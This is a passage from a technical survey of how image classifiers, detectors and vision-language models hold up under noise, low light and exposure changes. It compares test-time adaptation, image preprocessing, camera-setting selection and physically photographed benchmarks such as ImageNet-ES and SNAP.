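Within each category of corruption, this distance, averaged over the network, rises almost linearly with the error. A line fitted to speckle noise predicted ResNet-50's errors on the three other noises to within about 6 percentage points on average. The noises also shift the statistics in similar ways, and Schneider and colleagues suggest this is partly why training on Gaussian noise helps against other noises.

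### Training on the model's own confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and adjust the learned scale and shift, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, as well. Without labels, they need some other measure of success, and they use the entropy of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. Entropy is low when the network is confident, and confident predictions are more often correct. For each batch, Tent takes the normalization statistics from that batch, makes its predictions and then changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch. These parameters make up less than 1% of the network, so the rest of what it learned stays fixed.

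Tent's average error across ImageNet-C's corruptions and severity levels was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for updating the feature statistics alone. ANT averaged 50.2%, and Tent beat it on every corruption except the noise types, which ANT trains on.

*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026), a more recent comparison, reports results separately for each corruption. It tested ResNet-50 at level 5 in batches of 64. The table gives accuracies in per cent. ETA adds two filters to Tent, one to skip uncertain images and one to skip images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. CMF, a 2024 method, also filters images. It trains the network to predict consistently on each image and an altered copy, and repeatedly moves the weights back towards those of the original network.

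| Corruption | No adaptation | New statistics | Tent | ETA | CMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 3.0 | 16.2 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Shot noise | 3.7 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 39.8 |
| Impulse noise | 2.6 | 16.7 | 31.3 | 38.2 | 39.3 |
| Brightness | 59.1 | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.9 | 68.0 |
| Contrast | 5.4 | 16.9 | 26.3 | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| All 15 | 18.2 | 31.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 49.1 |

Brightness has the smallest gain in percentage points, but it also reduced accuracy the least. Measured against ResNet-50's 76.1% accuracy on clean images, new statistics recover 37% of the accuracy lost to brightness, 18% of that lost to Gaussian noise and 16% of that lost to contrast.

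The contrast result fits the statistics account poorly, since normalization should undo a contrast change exactly. Pooling statistics over a batch could explain this, because at level 5 it may leave detail at only about a tenth of its normal strength. Rounding and JPEG compression presumably contribute. The last two columns suggest that much of the information survives. CMF recovers 59% of the accuracy lost to contrast, compared with 47% for Gaussian noise and 52% for brightness. A network that can change $\gamma$ can amplify faint features, whereas new batch statistics alone only partly do so.

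The gains depend heavily on how severe the corruption is. On CIFAR-10-C, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) finds that Tent raises average accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at level 1 and from 56.5% to 81.4% at level 5. Results at level 5 alone, like those in the table, therefore overstate the benefit of adaptation for a mildly degraded camera.

### Models without batch normalization

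Removing batch normalization doesn't solve the problem. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with group normalization, which always computes its statistics over groups of features in the current image. This network's mCE was 72.4, better than the ordinary network's 76.7 but much worse than the 62.2 that the ordinary network reached with new statistics. They suggest that such networks still suffer from shifted features, but in a form that is harder to correct.

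Most vision transformers use layer normalization, which rescales each patch's vector by the mean and spread of that vector's own entries. It stores no statistics from training, so there are none to replace. It also doesn't undo a loss of contrast, because the transformer adds a position code to each patch. Lower contrast shrinks the patch's content but not the code. Rescaling their sum enlarges both by the same factor, so the content stays small relative to the code.

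NEO, a 2025 method, corrects such models just before classification by subtracting a running mean of the final features over the test images. In Sreeram and colleagues' tests on the transformer ViT-B/16, this raised accuracy under contrast from 32.6% to 58.6%, but under Gaussian noise only from 56.8% to 57.5%. This is the clearest support here for distinguishing a shared shift, which subtraction removes, from added variation, which it doesn't. On ResNet-50, however, NEO raised accuracy by less than 3 points under either corruption, perhaps because the faint detail was lost before the last layer.

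Without adaptation, this transformer did much worse under contrast than under noise, while ResNet-50 was close to useless under both. The usual claim that noise is more harmful than contrast therefore doesn't hold for every model.

NEO takes little compute, but it is not especially accurate. Without a time limit, some other method always beat it on the transformer. One alternative, SPA (2025), makes two altered copies of each test image, one with some of its low frequencies masked and one with noise added to its high frequencies. It then trains the model, while the model is in use, to give both copies the same prediction as the unaltered image. This is meant to make the model rely less on both fine grain and broad shading.

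Pretraining on a very large dataset may leave less of a shift to correct. Re-estimating the feature statistics at test time lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same design pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger pretrained version it worsened from 45.7 to 47.3. Schneider and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining can remove the shift in mean and variance. These networks still made many errors, so the corruptions must also harm them in other ways.

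### Where adaptation fails

#### Small batches

A mean and variance estimated from one image are unreliable. When Schneider and colleagues adapted ResNet-50 to single images and gave each image as much weight as the stored statistics ($N = 1$), its mCE rose to 118, close to the maximum of 129 for a classifier that is always wrong. With $N = 16$, single images gave an mCE of 71.4, better than without adaptation. Batches of 8 with a well-chosen $N$ lowered it to about 65, and batches larger than 32 to 64 images brought little further improvement. A system that receives camera frames one at a time can also keep a running average of the statistics over past frames.

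Tent has a more basic problem with single images, because it can always lower the entropy of one prediction by raising the model's confidence in the class it already favors. Newer methods try to avoid depending on batches. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026), for example, adapts a ViT-B/16 to ImageNet-C one image at a time, using the geometry of the model's classifier.

#### Mixed corruptions

Recomputing batch normalization's mean and variance on test images helps when all the images in a batch have the same corruption, but a single mean and variance can't suit both a washed-out image and a noisy one. When Schneider and colleagues mixed ImageNet-C's corruptions and severity levels, recomputing the statistics reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Group normalization did better on this mixture, with an error of 57.3%.

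The content of the images also affects a batch's feature statistics. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test set, because if a batch contained only one class, that class's typical features would look like a shift. A robot that spends an hour in one kitchen can't shuffle what it sees, so results on shuffled benchmarks probably overstate how well these methods would work in that kind of use.

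#### Long streams and bad starts

Entropy minimization trains a network on its own predictions. If the network becomes more confident in a wrong prediction, it is more likely to make similar mistakes on later images, and the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that such errors can accumulate. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same label with full confidence has zero entropy.

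In the table, the choice of images matters a lot under contrast, where ETA's filters add 19 points to Tent's accuracy. They add 6 points under Gaussian noise and almost nothing under brightness, where most predictions were already right. SHOT-IM, which adjusts the whole feature extractor, scored only 13.2% under contrast, less than new statistics alone. Wang and colleagues had a similar failure outside ImageNet-C when Tent raised the error of a network trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on photographed house numbers.

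Some methods guard against slow drift. SAR resets the network when the average entropy becomes suspiciously low, and CMF pulls the weights back towards their original values. Sreeram and colleagues reset every method between corruptions, so their accuracies cover at most 781 batches of one unchanging corruption and are weak evidence of how a method would perform on a camera that runs for weeks in changing light.

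Stopping adaptation early can be as risky as continuing it. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of extra computation per corruption and then froze the network, Tent had adapted to only 18 batches. Its accuracy on the remaining images was 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, because it had discarded the training statistics and its new running averages had not yet stabilized. SHOT-IM, which keeps the training statistics, stayed at 32%.

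#### Limited time

On the graphics card in these tests, ResNet-50 took 39 milliseconds per batch without adaptation, 41 with new statistics and 97 with Tent. If a batch arrives every 40 milliseconds and the system skips those it has no time for, Tent processes 41% of them. If skipped images count as failures, Tent classifies 16.6% of images correctly, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted network and 30.8% for new statistics. The simplest correction can therefore be the most accurate in a live system with no spare capacity.

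### Correcting the picture first

A correction to the picture itself works with any model and needs only one image. Histogram equalization is the standard example for lighting. In its basic form, it replaces each value $x$ with the share of the picture's pixels that are no brighter:

$$x' = F(x).$$

Suppose a lighting change replaces every value $x$ with $h(x)$, where $h$ is strictly increasing. The pixels keep their brightness order, so the share no brighter than $h(x)$ is still $F(x)$, the share that were no brighter than $x$ before the change, and the equalized picture is the same. In a greyscale picture, equalization therefore undoes contrast reduction, gamma errors and any other strictly increasing tone curve, as long as rounding and clipping haven't merged different values. It doesn't undo noise, which changes the order of the pixels.

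Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalization (CLAHE) does this separately in small regions, which also helps with uneven light, and it limits how steep $F$ can be. Without the limit, equalization would stretch the faint grain in a patch of plain sky over the full range from black to white. The limit also means that CLAHE only partly corrects severe losses of contrast.

Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for five epochs on images processed with CLAHE. The network's mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, with small improvements on nearly all corruptions, and its clean error fell from 23.87% to 23.55%. They compared the fine-tuned network with the original, so the five extra epochs of training may account for some of the gain. The improvement in mCE is much smaller than the 14.5 points from new batch statistics, but CLAHE doesn't require a batch of similarly damaged images.

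Denoising made Hendrycks and Dietterich's results worse, raising the mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. They used non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surroundings look similar, and set its strength from an estimate of the noise in each picture. This should have left clean pictures almost unchanged, but they think the filter removed subtle detail even from those, which cancelled the gains on noisy ones. They fine-tuned the network on pictures processed with CLAHE but don't mention doing the same with denoised pictures, so the unfamiliar smoothness may have contributed.

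The result is evidence against denoising every picture, since 12 of the 15 corruptions in the average aren't noise. It is weaker evidence against denoising pictures from a camera known to be noisy. A simple filter worked well in the 2017 test of Google's labelling service, where every picture had impulse noise. Similarly, the enhancer in DarkEQA helped with noisy pictures only at the darkest levels.

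Newer methods redraw each test picture to resemble the training data, using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. This is more flexible than a fixed filter, but Sreeram and colleagues cite a measurement in which one such method took 810 times as long as running the classifier alone. For the ResNet-50 in their tests, that would mean about half a second per picture instead of 0.6 milliseconds.

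## Photographs taken under controlled light and camera settings

Most of the results so far come from image files altered by software. Such tests can't show whether a network that handles computed noise also handles a photograph taken in a dim room. To find out, several research groups have photographed the same pictures or objects many times, changing only the light and the camera settings.

### Pictures on a screen and on paper

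*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of a television screen. The screen stood in a dark room with two lamps, either on or off, and displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes. A camera photographed each picture at many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture.

All three settings change the brightness of the photograph. Before the tone curve and clipping, it is proportional to

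$$\frac{L\,t\,S}{F^2},$$

where $L$ is the light from the scene, $t$ the time the shutter stays open, $S$ the ISO setting and $F$ the f-number, which is higher for a smaller aperture. The number of photons depends on $L\,t/F^2$ alone, because ISO only sets the gain. Two equally bright photographs can therefore differ greatly in noise. ISO 250 with 1/4 of a second gives the same brightness as ISO 16,000 with 1/256 of a second, but the second combination collects only a sixty-fourth of the light, so its ratio of signal to shot noise is eight times lower.

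Long exposures and wide apertures should cause little blur here, since the camera and the picture are still and the screen is flat. ImageNet-ES therefore mainly tests robustness to changes in brightness and noise.

The test half of the dataset uses 27 manual combinations of ISO (250, 2,000 or 16,000), shutter speed (1/4, 1/60 or 1/1,000 of a second) and aperture (f/5, f/9 or f/16). The validation half uses four values of each setting, for 64 combinations. The camera also took five shots of every picture on automatic exposure under each lighting condition.

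This grid covers a much wider range of settings than ordinary photography. The brightest of the 27 combinations is about 160,000 times (17 EV) brighter than the darkest, so no scene could be well exposed at all of them. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) notes that the validation half goes up to ISO 12,800, while the photographs in its own Flickr collection stop at 3,200. An average over the grid is therefore a stress test and a poor measure of accuracy in everyday use.

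A screen gives off its own light, so room lamps have a limited effect on it. For *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them under six combinations of light from a left and a right lamp. They took each picture with the same 27 settings and five automatic shots under each combination, producing the 192,000 photographs of ImageNet-ES Diverse. They left out the condition with the lamps off because the photographs came out black.

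The next table gives accuracies in per cent for six of the models tested. "Average" is the mean accuracy over the 27 manual settings, and "best" is the accuracy at the single manual setting where the model scored highest. The "best" column comes from the 2024 paper and the others from the 2025 paper.

| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, average | Screen, best | Prints, automatic | Prints, average |
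|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 84.0 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 86.8 | 33.6 | 21.4 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 89.0 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 94.7 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 94.2 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

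With the best setting, every model comes within 6 points of its accuracy on the original pictures, and the two largest models come within 1 point. Photographing a screen therefore lowers accuracy only a little by itself, and most of the loss comes from poor exposure.

Four of the six models do worse with automatic exposure than with an average manual setting, even though some manual settings are nearly useless. Baek and colleagues argue that automatic exposure is designed to produce images that people like, not images that suit a network. Alternatively, the camera may have set its exposure for the whole frame, including areas that the researchers later cropped out.

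Room light affected accuracy less than the camera settings did. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points in the four models compared, although with some manual settings the difference reached 18 points.

### Whether synthetic scores carry over

Good evidence on this would be scores for many models on both ImageNet-C and real photographs, but the 2024 paper has paired scores only for six versions of one ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned them on the 1,000 original pictures of the validation half, with different additions. "Colour changes" are simple operations such as colour jitter and solarizing. DeepAugment distorts pictures by running them through altered image-processing networks. In the last three rows, photographs from the validation half replace half of the training pictures. The figures are accuracies in per cent on the same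 200 classes.

| Added to crops and flips | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Photographs and colour changes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix add about 6 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on ImageNet-ES. Real photographs add less than 1 point on ImageNet-C and about 6 on ImageNet-ES. The rank correlation between the two scores across the six versions is 0.03, so in this experiment the ImageNet-C score did not predict the ImageNet-ES score.

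That is weak evidence about models in general. The fine-tuning used only 1,000 pictures, and the test photographs show only 1,000 different pictures, so differences of half a point mean little.

In the earlier table, a ResNet-50 with full DeepAugment and AugMix training beats the ordinary one by 21 points on automatic exposure and by 11 points on average across the manual settings. The paper lists a larger pretraining dataset for that network, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, the fine-tuning experiment doesn't show that synthetic training is no help with real photographs.

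Earlier papers disagreed in the same way about other kinds of natural images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic changes transferred little or not at all to natural ones, such as new photographs and video frames. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in some cases. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reporting that larger models and DeepAugment improved results on several sets of real images. Neither paper isolated exposure or sensor noise, so neither resolves the disagreement for lighting.

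Models trained at large scale tend to score high on ImageNet-ES, where OpenCLIP and DINOv2 lead. This roughly matches ImageNet-C, where large pretrained models also do far better than ResNet-50. The finer ranking is less predictable. For example, EfficientNet-B3 beats SwinV2-B on automatic exposure in both photographed sets, although it scores almost 4 points lower on the original pictures.

Photographing real scenes in low light avoids having to re-photograph images from a screen or a print. The best-known collection of such photographs is Exclusively Dark (ExDark), which Loh and Chan released in 2019. It has 7,363 low-light photographs of 12 kinds of object. They concluded that low light changes a network's features too deeply for simple invariance to illumination to solve the problem. However, ExDark has no well-lit photographs of the same scenes, so we can't tell from a low score alone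 whether the network did badly because of the darkness or because the scenes are harder.

### Real objects at 10 and 1,000 lux

For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) arranged real objects in 100 scenes, each with two to five objects of one kind on a grey cloth. There were ten kinds, including cups, laptops and ties. They kept each scene fixed and photographed it at 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day, and 10 lux, roughly twilight. They varied the shutter speed from 1/4,000 of a second to 30 seconds, the ISO from 100 to 6,400 and the aperture from f/5.6 to f/22, all in steps of 1 EV. After they discarded photographs that were almost entirely black or white, 37,558 remained.

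All 23 classifiers were most accurate on photographs exposed within about 2 EV of the camera's automatic choice, and less accurate on darker or brighter ones. In that range, 8 of the 10 best models matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy. Automatic exposure was therefore a sensible choice for these models, unlike in ImageNet-ES.

Underexposure did more harm than overexposure, so ImageNet-C's brightness corruption, which only brightens, leaves out the more damaging direction.

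The peak probably occurs because most training pictures are well exposed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos collected the camera data of 13 large image datasets and found that 50 to 80% of the pictures used automatic settings, with ISO values clustered between 100 and 400. Only about 3% of the images had all three settings on record, so the clustering is estimated from a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

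More varied training data seems to help. An unusually large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, stayed above 70% accuracy on photographs that were nearly black (5 EV under) or nearly white (8 EV over). It was trained on 2 billion captioned web images, with no synthetic changes except random cropping and erasing. These images had more varied exposures than most training data, but the network's size may also explain part of the result.

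Many models still did 10 to 50% worse on *SNAP* than on ImageNet overall, but not all of the gap is due to exposure. ImageNet's pictures of mobile phones mostly predate 2009, and networks trained on them often failed to recognise modern ones. Comparing good and bad exposures of the same phone avoids this problem.

The dataset also allows a test of whether the particular combination of settings matters when the exposure is the same. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped photographs of one scene with equal exposure and counted the groups in which the standard deviation of a model's accuracy exceeded its mean. This happened in nearly 10% of groups even for the five best models, and in over 20% for some others. If every photograph counts as right or wrong and a share $a$ of a group is right, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is

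$$\frac{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{a} = \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}},$$

which exceeds 1 only when $a$ is below one half. On that reading, the measure counts groups in which the model is sometimes right but usually wrong. It misses a model that gets 60% of a group right, which is just as inconsistent, so it probably understates the problem.

Photographs taken at different settings but equal exposure look very similar, though they aren't identical. At 10 lux, a short exposure at ISO 6,400 has considerably more noise than a long one at ISO 100. Some of the inconsistency may therefore be a response to this noise and not to imperceptible changes.

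### Adapting the camera instead of the model

If a better exposure recovers most of the lost accuracy, a system could adjust its camera and leave the network alone. Baek and colleagues propose a method for this called Lens. The camera photographs a scene with several settings $p$, the network classifies each capture $x_p$, and Lens keeps the one with the most confident prediction:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\ \max_c\ P(c \mid x_p),$$

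where $P(c \mid x_p)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. This needs no labels or training. The next table shows the accuracy in per cent, averaged over 12 models.

| Choice of capture | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Random manual setting | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| One fixed setting for everything | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best capture for each scene, chosen with the labels | 95.4 | 77.3 |

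Lens scores about 26 points higher than automatic exposure on both sets. On the prints, though, one fixed setting gives almost all of that gain, and choosing a capture for each scene adds only 1.5 points.

On the screen, Lens seems to gain 12 points over a fixed setting, but Baek and colleagues chose that setting to suit both the screen and prints. The 2024 paper reports the best manual setting for the screen alone, which beats Lens for all 11 models that appear in both papers. With ResNet-50, for example, accuracy is 80.1% with the manual setting and 78.6% with Lens. This comparison favors the manual setting, because the researchers picked it for each model using the test labels. Still, a user who knows roughly what the camera will see might do as well by setting the exposure once.

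The last row of the table is a loose upper limit because it counts a scene as correct if the network is right on any of the 27 captures, even by luck. A network with a 10% chance of being right on each capture would reach 94% if its guesses were independent. Captures of one scene are far from independent, but luck probably explains why the figure for the screen is higher than the models' 90.7% on the original pictures.

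Baek and colleagues compared Lens with test-time adaptation on the automatic exposures. Adaptation adjusts the network, so it can't restore detail that clipping has erased, though a new photograph can record it. With ResNet-18 on the screen photographs, re-estimating feature statistics or using Tent lowered accuracy from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%, while Lens reached 73.8%. On the prints, adaptation raised accuracy from 13.1% to at most 20.0%, and Lens reached 34.6%.

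#### The cost of extra captures

Baek and colleagues report that all 27 captures of a scene take 2.41 seconds, and that the 18 with the shortest shutter times take 0.16 seconds. These figures are the sums of the shutter times (nine captures each at 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second), so they leave out the time needed to change the settings, read the sensor and save the file. When recording ImageNet-ES, the researchers paused for one second between settings. A purpose-built camera could be much faster than that, but 0.16 seconds is a lower limit for the 18 captures.

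Using fewer captures also lowers accuracy when light is scarce. EfficientNet-B0 with Lens classified 39.6% of the prints correctly with all 27 captures, about 33% with six, and 31.4% with the 18 fastest, compared with 19.9% with automatic exposure. On the screen, which is bright enough for short exposures, the reduced sets did about as well as the full set.

#### Combining captures

A confident prediction can be wrong, and Lens relies on a single capture. Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, combine several instead, in a method called MVP for vision-language models such as CLIP. It works in four steps:

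1. The camera takes up to 27 captures of the scene, and the program makes 63 cropped or flipped copies of each.
2. The program compares the mean and variance of CLIP's early features with stored values from ordinary ImageNet pictures, and keeps the five captures that come closest.
3. Of the 320 versions of these five captures, it keeps the 3% with the lowest entropy, which are the most confident predictions.
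4. These remaining versions vote on the class.

The next table gives accuracies in per cent for a CLIP model with learned prompts.

| Method | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 52.6 | 39.5 |
| Lens | 84.4 | 64.7 |
| Filtering and voting over all 27 captures | 87.3 | 66.4 |
| MVP, 27 captures | 87.9 | 67.3 |
| MVP, 6 captures | 86.7 | 63.8 |

Voting accounts for most of the improvement over Lens, and selecting captures by their features adds less than 1 point. With 27 captures, the whole process takes roughly four times as long as automatic exposure. Im and colleagues recommend the method for still scenes such as inspection and fixed surveillance, since a moving object would be in a different place in each capture.

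To test whether software could replace the extra captures, they also added artificial changes in brightness, hue and saturation to the automatic exposures inside seven existing adaptation methods. Accuracy on the screen photographs fell for all seven, by up to 8 points, and hardly changed on the prints. At least with these methods, altering existing images did not replace taking new exposures.

### How much depends on the set-up

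These gains are all relative to automatic exposure, which a later test suggests did unusually badly in the original set-up. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures and photographed them with a Sony camera at five light levels. They used the same 27 manual settings and tried two print sizes, each with and without zoom. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over 12 model configurations. The first row is for the same 20 pictures in the released ImageNet-ES Diverse.

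| Photographs | Automatic | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best capture for each scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 |
| Small print | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

In all four new versions, Lens is 0.6 to 1.6 points behind automatic exposure, a difference too small to matter with 20 pictures. The choice of pictures can't explain why Lens lost its lead, because it is still 21 points ahead on the released photographs of the same 20 pictures.

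Print size affected accuracy more than any method of choosing the exposure. Increasing the width of a typical print from about 2 cm to 13 cm raised accuracy on automatic exposure by 32 points. The released crops are usually under 300 pixels wide, close to the width of crops from the small prints, so low scores on ImageNet-ES Diverse may partly reflect lost detail rather than bad light.

A small picture could also come out too dark if white paper fills most of the frame, because the camera may expose for the paper. Yuan and colleagues consider this plausible because the released photographs taken with automatic exposure often look dark, but they can't check it without the uncropped photographs. Differences in print quality, lamps or camera software are other possible explanations.

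The new photographs also give evidence on whether training with synthetic augmentation helps. On automatic exposures of the small prints, ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 64.3%, while the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 20.0%. On automatic exposures of the large prints, they scored 71.0% and 70.0%. Averaged over all 27 manual settings, however, the augmented network was 8.5 points ahead on the large prints. It therefore did better on badly exposed pictures as well as on small, coarse ones, though the sample is too small to say by how much.

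Datasets made by photographing prints or screens keep the first camera's clipped highlights and noise, as do simulations that start from a finished image file. Neither paper nor a screen reproduces the full range of light in a sunny street. These datasets may therefore understate both the damage from a bad exposure and the benefit of a good one.

Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under reflected light, front light and backlight. Accuracy averaged 62.5% with automatic exposure and 51.4% with Lens. There were only 12 combinations of object and light, so each one changes a model's score by about 8 points. Lens also chose from 288 captures instead of 27, which gave it more chances to pick one that the model misclassified with high confidence. Even so, for nearly every combination, at least one of the 288 captures led to a correct answer.

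## Detectors, vision-language models and robots

The tests so far mostly measure whether a network can identify the one object in a picture. A detector must also locate each object, a vision-language model answers questions about a scene, and a robot acts on one image after another. The same noise or low light can cause different mistakes in these tasks, and each kind of score can miss some of them.

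### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, names the object and gives a confidence score. The usual test compares each box with one that a person drew, using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes share}}{\text{area that the two boxes cover together}}.$$

A box counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU exceeds a threshold. To score one class of object, the evaluator ranks all boxes for that class by confidence and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve,

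$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

where $p(r)$ is the best precision the detector reaches at a recall of $r$ or more. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over all classes. The main COCO score also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95.

Suppose the test images contain three cups, and the detector returns three boxes. In order of decreasing confidence, the first is correct, the second is false and the third correctly locates another cup. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 1/3, then 2/3 up to a recall of 2/3, and zero after that because the detector never finds the third cup. The AP is 0.56. If noise makes the detector miss the second cup too, the AP falls to 0.33. If noise instead leaves the boxes unchanged but moves the false one to the top of the ranking, the AP falls to 0.44.

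Detectors can also lose mAP by placing a box slightly off target, an error that classifiers can't make. A box 100 pixels wide that is 10 pixels too far left has an IoU of 0.82 and passes seven of the ten thresholds. The same shift on a box 20 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.33 and fails them all.

mAP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. If darkness halves every score, mAP stays the same as long as the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes. But a car or robot that ignores boxes below a fixed confidence would lose many of them, so mAP can understate how much darkness harms detection in use.

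Noise should make small objects especially hard to detect. A cup 32 pixels wide in a large photograph has as few pixels as a whole CIFAR-10 image, but level 5 Gaussian noise is nearly four times as strong in the photograph as in CIFAR-10-C.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) brought ImageNet-C's corruptions to detection in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They applied every corruption at every level to every test image from COCO and two other datasets, one of street scenes. Standard detectors of the time kept as little as 30 to 60% of their original performance. Their COCO version is called COCO-C, but later papers used that name for different datasets, so COCO-C scores aren't always comparable. In one of these later datasets, each image gets only one corruption at one level.

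#### Three families of corruption

Becker and colleagues built the COCO-Degradation benchmark with the operations whose strength they measured. It applies 59 operations at five levels to 5,000 COCO photographs. Of the operations, 19 come from the ImageNet-C family, 24 from image-quality research and 16 from simulations of camera faults. The main test uses YOLOv10-m, a fast detector that finds all objects in one pass. Becker and colleagues repeat the test with two other YOLO detectors and RT-DETR, which uses a transformer.

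At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C operations generally lower mAP more than those from image-quality research. Becker and colleagues say this is because ImageNet-C is meant to stress models, while the image-quality operations cover the range of quality that people notice.

For noise, a difference in strength may be a sufficient explanation. The strongest white noise in the image-quality suite has a PSNR of 20.5 dB, between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. Five of the suite's 24 operations, including impulse noise, apparently left the pictures unchanged at every level, which makes the whole suite look milder. The comparison is fairer for brightening, at least at level 5, where the two suites change the pixels by similar amounts.

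The simulated camera faults include abrupt failures that the other two families don't reproduce. The faults also differ greatly in strength at the same level, so severity levels are no more reliable for comparison here than in classification.

Geometric changes such as ImageNet-C's elastic transform move parts of the picture but not the boxes people drew around objects. A detector may therefore lose points for correctly boxing an object that has moved. Noise and lighting changes don't have this problem because they leave every object in place.

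### Vision-language models under noise and darkness

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests VLMs with 49 kinds of image change. It applies 42 of these at low, mid and high strength and the other seven, such as flips, at a single strength, which makes 133 altered versions of each picture. The main results cover nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter.

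The questions come from two tests. MMBench has questions about the content of pictures, and the nine models answer 88% of them correctly on average. They average 36% on MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions in 30 subjects, with ten options per question.

Saxena and colleagues report sampling 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, but their accuracies are consistent with a total of 324 questions. For example, an accuracy of 31.5% is impossible with 532 questions, since 167 correct answers would give 31.4% and 168 would give 31.6%. With 324 questions, a drop of less than about 3 points in a single model could easily be due to chance.

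Most of the noise is mild by ImageNet-C's standards. The next table compares the settings, assuming the shot-noise scale means the same in both benchmarks.

| Noise | Low, mid, high | ImageNet-C level closest to "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian ($\sigma$) | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | Between 1 and 2 |
| Shot ($c$) | 25, 10, 5 | 4 |
| Salt and pepper ($p$) | 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 | Between 2 and 3 |
| Speckle ($\sigma$) | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | Between 2 and 3 |

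At the high setting, shot noise on a mid-grey pixel has a standard deviation of 0.32, three times that of the Gaussian noise. This probably explains why shot noise is often among the five most harmful changes on MMBench and Gaussian noise never is. The benchmark therefore can't show that VLMs withstand strong Gaussian noise.

The next table shows how many percentage points each family loses on MMBench at the high setting.

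| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging (upsampling) | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Solarizing | 9.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
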